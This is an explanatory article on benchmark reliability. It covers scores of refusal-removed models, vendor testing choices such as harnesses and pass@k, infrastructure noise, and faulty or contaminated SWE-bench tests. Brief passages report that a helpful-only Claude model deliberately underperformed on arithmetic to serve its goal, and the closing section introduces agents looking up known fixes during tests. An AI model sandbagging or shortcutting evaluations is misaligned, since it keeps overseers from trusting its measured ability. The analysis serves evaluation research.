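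Tool use may be a weak point for altered models. An agent has to follow a format exactly at every step, and in DreamFast's comparison even the copies that stayed good at arithmetic got slightly worse at following instructions. A loss that small would hardly affect a chat but could make an agent fail. The Llama copy failed so completely, though, that a faulty file or template is again a possible cause.

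Gemma 4 31B's rise from 1 success to 21 on security tasks can't be called specific to security, because the Gemma pairs showed a comparable gap in ordinary coding. David and Gervais had set themselves a rule that they would call a gap specific to security only if ordinary coding showed no such gap. Without the coding tasks, the rise would have looked like proof that safety training suppresses legitimate security work. Refusals don't explain the rise either, because neither version of the 31-billion-parameter model refused anything, and telling the original that the work was authorised didn't improve its results.

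### Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

Models often refuse security tasks, so security test scores mix two effects of removing refusals. The model attempts more tasks, and its ability to solve them may change. Suppose the original model attempts 60% of the tasks and solves half of those, for a score of 30%. A copy with refusals removed attempts all of them and solves 40%. The score rises by 10 percentage points, even though the success rate on attempted tasks falls from 50% to 40%.

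In practice, too, a model can refuse fewer harmless tasks and still perform worse on them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter agent, one trained with a separate safety check and one without. The version without the check refused fewer harmless tasks (7% versus 15%) but had a lower quality score on them (0.42 versus 0.61).

In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in defensive work. They compared Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B with publicly available copies modified to remove refusals. The models had to identify whether code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness and locate the vulnerable lines. The Gemma pair also had to find the root cause in Java programs and write repairs. Each request was worded in three ways: neutrally, with a statement that the review was authorised, and with professional security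 terms.

The table shows percentage scores over all three wordings. For tasks that involve finding a line, the score is how often the model's first choice was right.

| Task | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether code is vulnerable | 58.4 → 57.2 | 55.7 → 56.8 |
| Naming the type of weakness | 19.3 → 18.5 | 13.5 → 15.8 |
| Finding a vulnerable line | 9.0 → 10.1 | 4.1 → 7.0 |
| Finding the root cause | 29.4 → 28.3 | – |

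All the models did poorly at this work. On the first task, guessing would score 50% if half the samples were vulnerable. Most of the gaps between the originals and their copies are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is Qwen's gain at finding vulnerable lines, which is more than two standard errors even if the three wordings of each question are counted as one question.

Refusals can't explain that gain, because both Qwen versions gave usable answers at least about 98% of the time when Li and colleagues first tested them on this kind of task. The altered copy may have become better at the task, or just more likely to name a line where the original reported none. The second explanation would fit Fafuła's finding that altered models can change their decisions even on questions that wouldn't prompt a refusal.

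Wording affected the original models' accuracy even when they answered. The original Gemma named the type of weakness correctly 23.0% of the time with neutral wording and 17.3% when told the review was authorised. Its copy scored 18.0% and 18.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that security language may make a safety-trained model answer less well as well as less often. The original's drop is only about two standard errors, with about 400 questions per wording, so their suggestion needs a larger test.

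Repair is the closest of these tasks to everyday programming, and it can be checked by running the code. Li and colleagues put each proposed patch through a series of checks: whether the answer contained a usable patch, whether it could be applied to the project, whether the project still compiled, and whether the patch passed the final tests. With neutral wording, the Gemma pair produced these results:

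| Language | Vulnerabilities | Usable patches | Repairs that passed the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 32 → 40 | 2 → 1 |
| Python | 71 | 68 → 61 | 6 → 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 62 → 54 | 7 → 4 |

The original model repaired 15 of the 195 vulnerabilities, and the copy with refusals removed repaired 10. That difference is about one standard error, which is too small to show that removing refusals hurt the model, but it doesn't support the idea that removing them makes a model better at fixing code.

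The copy outperforms the original only when the prompt departs from neutral wording. On the Java tasks, the original produced 32 usable patches with neutral wording, 13 when told that the review was authorised and 8 with security terms. Across all three wordings, the original produced 53 usable patches and 2 successful repairs, while the copy produced 120 and 6. Five of the copy's six successes came from the two security wordings. The success rates per usable patch were similar, at 5.0% for the copy and 3.8% for the original, so most of the copy's advantage came from supplying usable patches more often. Some of the original's missing patches may have been answers without a proper patch rather than refusals.

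That advantage is useful to a security team that writes its prompts in security terms. It would mislead someone choosing a model for ordinary programming, where models have little reason to refuse requests.

In Li and colleagues' study, the original Gemma 4 31B repaired 15 vulnerabilities in real projects when it could reply directly with a patch. In David and Gervais's study, the same model worked as an agent and completed none of eight small repairs in 40 attempts. This contrast makes it still more likely that the agent harness, or the model file used with it, caused that failure.

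### The missing test on whole projects

A fairer test of agents would compare an original model with its refusal-removed copy on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects. No such comparison seems to have been published. The closest evidence is OpenAI's equal SWE-bench scores for two versions of o1-preview, but one of those versions had never been trained to refuse, so the scores can't show whether removing refusals harms a model.

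The closest evidence from Terminal-Bench, a command-line test, is a vendor's own result. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports 42% for the original GLM 5.1 and 38% for the company's altered version. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists 89 tasks in the current version of Terminal-Bench. If Multiverse used about that many tasks, the altered model solved roughly four fewer, a drop of about half the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

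In the company's LiveCodeBench results, GLM 5.1's score rose from 25.6% to 30.2%, and Qwen's fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. GLM's score is oddly low compared with the smaller Qwen model's, so the test settings may have lowered it.

Multiverse Computing's edit also had a different target, removing restrictions on politically sensitive topics but keeping refusals of harmful requests. The company then used what it calls a "healing process" to restore the models' accuracy. The scores show that a company can change what a model will discuss and keep most of its ability, but they are weak evidence of how a model performs after someone strips its safety training and publishes it without repair.

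Developers could supply better evidence from their helpful-only models, but these have faults too. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* examined several, including three from Anthropic. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 was much more likely than the ordinary version to do badly at arithmetic on purpose when a high score would have interfered with its assigned goal. A tester would need to read the models' reasoning as well as their scores to rule out deliberate underperformance.

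Without a paired test on whole projects, it is unknown whether a refusal-removed copy keeps track of a long task, recovers from a failed command or stops when the work is done. Short tests are also poor at detecting the tiny losses that would matter most. In the simple 50-step calculation, a fall in per-step reliability from 99.0% to 98.8% would lower an agent's success rate from about 61% to 55%. That drop is close to two standard errors on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, even without pairing. Detecting the 0.2-point fall in per-step reliability directly would take more than 20,000 single-step questions.

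SWE-bench Verified would suit the mid-sized models that people most often alter, but it has become too easy for the strongest ones. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, about what Young's best models scored on GSM8K.

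## How companies produce their coding and agent scores

Nobody seems to have tested models with refusals removed on whole software projects, so anyone choosing a model for agent work relies largely on the scores that developers publish for the original models. Each score depends on a dozen or so choices, most of which the developer makes.

### One score, taken apart

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguard classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 300 pages. Its summary table has this row for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of practical jobs at a computer's command line (scores in per cent):

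| Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 (Codex CLI) | 70.7 (Gemini CLI) |

Opus 4.8 is an earlier Claude model, and Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses that OpenAI and Google built for their own models. The row lists the harness for the OpenAI and Google models but not for the Claude models. The remaining details are in the caption and in a separate entry on the benchmark a couple of pages later.

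| Choice | What Anthropic did to get 88.0% | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final Mythos 5, without Fable 5's extra safeguards | Column heading, explained in the introduction |
| Tasks | All 89, with none excluded | Separate entry |
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent | Separate entry |
| Thinking effort | "High" | Separate entry (the caption gives "max" as the default) |
| Time limit | The benchmark's standard limit | Separate entry |
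| Memory limit | Three times the benchmark's specification | Separate entry |
| Token limit | At most 1 million tokens of context | Caption |
| Attempts | Five per task, 445 in all | Separate entry |
| Grader and averaging | The benchmark's own tests, averaged over all attempts | Separate entry, as "mean reward" |

The thinking effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually helps but takes longer, and an agent that runs out of time fails the task. That may be why Anthropic used "high" here instead of its usual "max", though the entry gives no reason.

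A grader for agents should check what the agent did rather than what it reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Terminal-Bench's tests check this kind of outcome.

A score of 88.0% means about 392 successes in 445 attempts. The standard error would be 1.5 pp if all the attempts were independent, but the model makes five attempts at each of 89 tasks, and attempts at the same task aren't independent. If it solved each task either every time or never, the repeat attempts would add no information, and the standard error would be 3.4 pp. The true standard error lies between these two values.

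Anthropic had a sensible reason to switch from its previous harness, Terminus-2. The way Terminus-2 waits for commands caused 2.7 times as many timeouts at the second-highest effort level, "xhigh". The 82.7% for Opus 4.8 also comes from the new harness, so the two Claude scores are comparable with each other but not with older Terminus-2 scores.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less simple, because the separate entry gives three scores for that model:

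- 83.4% with OpenAI's own Codex harness
- 83% when Anthropic ran it with mini-SWE-agent, on the same kind of machines it used for Claude
- 81% when Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, ran it with mini-SWE-agent

Mythos 5's lead is therefore between 4.6 and 7 points. Fable 5's lead is 0.9 points in the summary table and would be 3.3 with Harbor's figure. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a classifier switched the work to Opus 4.8. The fairest comparison is probably on matching machines, where Mythos 5 leads by 5 points. That is between one and two standard errors, depending on how much independent evidence repeated attempts provide. A task-by-task comparison could settle whether the lead is real, but the entry doesn't include one.

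Other scores in the same document come from different procedures. FrontierCode, a set of software engineering tasks from the company Cognition, has two subsets, Diamond and Main. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main, so a report that it "scored 46% on FrontierCode" would be true but incomplete.

ProgramBench tests whether an agent can rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. Anthropic dropped 34 of its 200 tasks because even the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, which suggests that the tests for those tasks are unreliable. It applied the same rule to Opus 4.8, so the comparison between the two Claude models is fair, but neither score can be compared with scores on all 200 tasks.

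Companies can also leave out tasks for practical reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. Suppose a model solved 70% of the 477. Its score on all 500 could be as low as 66.8%, if it failed all the missing problems, or as high as 71.4%, if it solved them all.

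When a model does the grading, the choice of grader can affect scores more than any of the factors above. The model that originally graded DRACO, a test of long research reports, is no longer available, so Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that, according to DRACO's designers, changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Mythos 5's score of 86.4% is therefore not comparable with the scores in the original DRACO paper.

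### Several attempts at one task

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic averaged five attempts per task. This estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, more precisely than one attempt per task would, without making the test easier. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is an easier standard.

To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Then

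pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

For example, a model might solve a task in 3 of 10 attempts. For k = 1, there are 10 ways to choose one attempt, and 7 of those attempts failed, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 35 of those groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The tester calculates pass@k this way for every task and averages the results.

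The same record can thus produce a score of 30% or 71%, so a score is hard to interpret without its k. How much pass@k exceeds pass@1 depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@3 are both 30%. If it solves every task in three of ten attempts, its pass@1 is still 30%, but its pass@3 is 71%.

Pass@3 also depends on being able to tell which of the three attempts worked. The benchmark has tests for this, but a programmer who asks for three versions of a repair usually doesn't, and has to choose one without them.

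**Majority voting** submits the most common answer. If all the wrong attempts agree, at least two of three attempts drawn from the ten above must be right to win the vote. That happens in 22 of the 120 possible groups, or 18%, which is worse than a single attempt. But if all ten attempts vote and no wrong answer occurs more than twice, the three right ones win. Voting therefore helps when a model's wrong answers vary and hurts when it keeps making the same mistake. It suits mathematics better than code, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

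**Choosing with a scorer** means having another program or model rate the attempts and submitting the one rated highest. With three attempts, a perfect scorer would reach the full 71%, and one that chose at random would get 30%. A scorer that picked a correct attempt in four out of five cases where one existed would get about 57%. This can be a fair way to use a model if the scorer has no access to the benchmark's hidden tests, but the result reflects both the model and the scorer, and it costs at least three times as much as a single attempt.

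Vendors' tables use several of these measures. FrontierSWE gives agents 20 hours for each of 17 very large engineering problems, and ranks models both by their average over five trials and by their best trial. On BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent finds obscure information on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone and 93.3% when several copies worked together. Anthropic labels both figures, but people who repeat the higher one can easily leave out the label.

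### Luck and machines

Scores vary between runs even when the settings stay the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A model's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. Averaging five runs would reduce a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.7. Many papers report a single run, and the researchers warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

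The computers that run the test also affect the score. An agent installs software, runs programs and waits for tests to finish, and it fails if the machine stops it for using too much memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's machines shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's memory specification even for a moment, while the leaderboard's machines allowed brief overruns.

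Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of computing resources, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The share of tasks that failed because of the machines fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict limits.

Most of that rise came above the threefold level. Below it, changes in the success rate were within the noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold level and no limit, machine failures fell by another 1.6 points but successes rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that increase, and Anthropic attributes the extra successes to methods that only work on a machine with ample resources. In one statistics task, some models started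 by installing a large set of standard software and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and never reached the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer computing resources. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and says the pattern seems to hold for others, though it hasn't tested them rigorously. It advises readers to be sceptical of score differences below 3 points unless the test conditions match.

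An agent's score also depends on what it can look up. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, sealed off each project's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Anthropic reports 69.2% for the same model and benchmark.

These effects are larger than most of the losses Young and others found after removing refusals, which were measured on short tests that don't depend on the machine in this way. Someone selling an altered copy could run it as an agent on a machine with more memory than the original developer used, compare the result with the developer's published score, and report a gain that came entirely from the extra memory. The comparison is meaningful only if the same tester ran both models under the same conditions.

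### One model at 70% and 100%

Changing the harness can move a score much further. The best-documented case involves a puzzle benchmark rather than a coding test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces this benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation built from unfamiliar turn-based puzzles. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the puzzles, and the score takes into account how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

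The foundation keeps its standard harness plain so that every company's model gets the same treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the harness handled the model's memory. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

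OpenAI changed both by keeping the reasoning and turning on "compaction", which summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. The score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied that it doesn't use provider-specific settings for its official scores, to keep comparisons fair.

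ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's next model both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each effort level on games that aren't public. The adapted harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, adapted harness (%) | Cost, standard harness (thousands of dollars) | Cost, adapted harness (thousands of dollars) |
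|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

Changing the effort setting alone moved the score by 45 points with the standard harness but by about 3 with the adapted one, and every run with the adapted harness cost less. The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best score and come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

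OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. The Next Web objected that the model scores 62.7% on the benchmark's standard harness, and noted that ARC Prize had published both numbers on launch day. Comparing 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol would credit the newer model with the effect of a better harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

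In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to a Portuguese-language article from TecStudio (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it did so only with the adapted set-up. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Both figures are correct, but they were measured under different conditions. The 70.3% comes from a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model and leaves the model to decide what to write down and remember. It is the better figure for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with another company's model, and for tracking progress, since the adapted score had almost no room left to rise. The 100% shows what the model can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what customers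 get in the company's products.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, which let the model write and run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to navigate, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

A high score in a developer's own harness therefore may not hold when someone runs the model in different software, as people who download open-weight models, altered or not, often do.

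### Why developers test their own models

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so the settings should be those that people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex work that way. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that few customers would encounter. OpenAI adds that this wasn't the first low public score caused by a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

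Outside tests of models with refusals removed support the general point. In Abliterlitics' first run of Qwen3.5-27B, a length limit cut off so many answers that the original model scored poorly on school arithmetic. Someone who knew how much the model tends to write would probably have set a higher limit.

Developers also have access that outsiders lack. Mythos 5 scored 79.4% on the longest version of GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs. Customers can't reproduce that result because the problems exceed the 1-million-token limit of Anthropic's public service. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, take the model longer than the one hour the service allows. Developers can also reserve machines for testing, while outsiders share the service with other customers. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because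 the service slows down when busy, but hasn't measured the effect.

Companies sometimes publish results that don't favor their own models. Anthropic had three Terminal-Bench figures for GPT-5.5 and put the highest in its summary table, which made its own lead look smaller. When it ran GPT-5.5 itself, it got a better result than the leaderboard's maintainer had. The same table shows Mythos 5 slightly behind an older model, Mythos Preview, on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (64.5% against 64.7%) and on OSWorld, a test of computer use (85.0% against 85.4%).

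The argument from expertise is weaker when a company tests somebody else's model. Anthropic knows how to get the best results from Claude but lacks that advantage with Gemini, for which it used the highest score on the public leaderboard. If each developer tunes its own model and takes rivals' scores from elsewhere, the differences between scores partly reflect tuning as well as the models themselves.

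### What a vendor can choose

Critics of company-run tests object that a vendor can choose among many genuine results and has an obvious reason to prefer some of them. They rarely accuse anyone of inventing scores.

Vendors choose which benchmarks to report. For the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published graphs for nine tests, one of which is its own internal benchmark. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the graphs "somewhat selected" to favour OpenAI's models and notes that some show no rival models. Vendors also decide when a test has stopped being useful, and readers can't check whether a disappointing result influenced the decision. Dropping a benchmark can be reasonable. Anthropic, for example, plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, on which Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, because there is little room left to improve.

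The settings for a rival's model matter as much as those for the vendor's own. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also disclosed that Fable's result left out nine tasks in which a weaker model had taken over. Mowshowitz objects that the first graph in OpenAI's announcement shows Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, where it is extremely expensive, and he sees no reason for that choice. Maximum effort can also improve a rival's ranking. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 leads at that setting but ties with the others at the next level down.

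Unreported runs are harder to detect. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the low end of what Bjarnason and colleagues found. A company that ran the test five times and published only the best result would gain about 1.7 points on average, or about 2.3 with ten runs. It could still truthfully call the result a single-attempt score. Trying several harnesses or effort levels and keeping the best result would add more, because scores differ between these setups by more than chance.

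The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have overstated their quality, just as the best of ten runs does. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

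Agent tests now get more attention than chat votes, and companies could report only their best results on these too. Chatbot Arena's operators had a record of the private versions, but when a company runs a public benchmark on its own machines, nobody outside can count the attempts. This kind of selection is harder when the tasks are hidden and the benchmark's owner runs the test. ARC Prize publishes the result at every effort level and has said that its leaderboard will show both harnesses, clearly labelled, so readers can see which results a headline figure leaves out.

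## When a high coding score does not mean the work was done

Even when a developer publishes every setting behind a coding score, the benchmark's tests may not reliably separate correct fixes from faulty ones. On SWE-bench, an agent can fail with a correct fix, pass with a faulty one, or pass because it has already seen the answer.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

Each task began as a problem that somebody reported in one of 12 public Python projects. A programmer later fixed it and usually added or edited some tests at the same time. SWE-bench gives the agent the text of the report and the project's repository, meaning its full set of files, as it stood before the fix. The agent returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees:

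- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed
- regression tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass

The patch has to pass all the tests, and nobody reads it. The programmer wrote the new tests to check one particular fix, so they may not suit a different one. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The bug report describes a date form that crashes when someone submits an enormous year, but doesn't specify what the form should return instead. The hidden test requires exactly "0-0-0", so a repair fails if it stops the crash but returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates.

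OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the 500 that remained as a "human-validated" subset. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that this review measured only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch, not whether they accept a bad one.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining hard tasks had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

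OpenAI checked the tests for the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one way of writing the repair | 35.5% | The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the report never mentions |
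| Tests too wide: they check things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three problems, the task describes one, and the tests check all three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

These percentages cover only the hardest tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't cover may contain more. If nobody could pass those 82 without already having the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Yet Vals AI has listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, which means the model failed only 18 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 64 of the 82 faulty ones.

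OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of those passes may be legitimate. A strong model might guess a natural name like `get_annotation` or infer it from the surrounding code. But guesswork seems unlikely to explain all 64, and the obvious alternative is memorization of the original fix.

### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new option, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model named the option and placed it in roughly the right release of Django.

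The company then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every Verified task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task information the tested model produced beyond what it had been given, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Gemini gave details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from only the task's ID.

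This is good evidence that models from three companies had trained on some of the answers. We can't tell how many points this affected their scores by, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, and a model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it while working.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the extent of this leakage. They gave models a task's identification number and a little of its description, revealed more in stages, and had human experts judge whether the replies contained anything the models hadn't been told. For every model tested, more than 65% of the Verified tasks showed signs of leakage, and for more than 18%, the model recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests.

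The 18% figure is better evidence of memorised answers. The larger figure also counts cases where a model named the right file, which models can often work out. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models named the right file paths up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by rewording the reports, renaming the files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what the software did. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

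| Model | Familiar version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the reports made little difference. In the three models tested on each change separately, renaming hurt performance most, and agents spent most of their extra steps navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

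The losses of 6 to 14 percentage points probably overstate the effect of memorised answers. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it, and knowing a codebase well is a real skill. Chen and colleagues argue that the disguise doesn't make the tasks themselves harder, because GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% both with and without it on 110 tasks written after the model's release. But the model solved only 19 of those tasks, too few to rule out a loss like the one on Verified. Losing a quarter of the 19, as it did there, would mean about five tasks, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

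### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. In February the company had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticized the benchmark's tests. It describes an audit of 100 random tasks, with Claude doing much of the analysis. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. One task could be passed only with a wrong answer, because its tests expected an "is not one of" check to return false for a value that was not in the list.

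By July 2026 OpenAI had reached a similar view. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description asks for one space, although the hidden test requires two.

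The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The counts may differ so much because judging a test too lenient requires imagining wrong fixes that would still pass it.

### Good repairs that fail and bad ones that pass

Aggarwal and Hu examined how overly strict tests affect scores. They had two AI models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that a reasonable, correct repair could fail. They flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The 30 best public entries on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

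Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on those tasks without breaking anything else. Under the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they did the same for tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of failed patches then passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, the top entries' scores would rise by 7 to 12 percentage points. That is an upper limit, because a patch can pass a looser test and still be wrong.

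In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, in which wrong patches pass the tests. They used AI models to write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests to catch them. One Django task requires converting a password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

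About one in five of the patches from the top 30 agents that had originally passed (2,184 of 11,041) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of these rejections may be unfair, since the new tests were built around the original fix and could themselves be too strict, although Yu and colleagues rewrote those that seemed tied to it. They strengthened a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. *Veritas* (2026) reports the same fault in a newer benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the tests for 6 of the 66 tasks accepted a deliberately corrupted result.

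Overly strict tests lower a model's score and weak tests raise it, but the two errors may not cancel out. A model that writes conventional code may lose little to strict tests, while one that does the minimum may gain a lot from weak ones. Correcting each error changed the leaderboard rankings.

### Looking up the fix

An agent that hasn't memorised an answer may still be able to find it. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the real fix is usually online. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia studied how often agents look for it. They ran three open-weight models three times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. They removed later versions of each project from the agents' machines.

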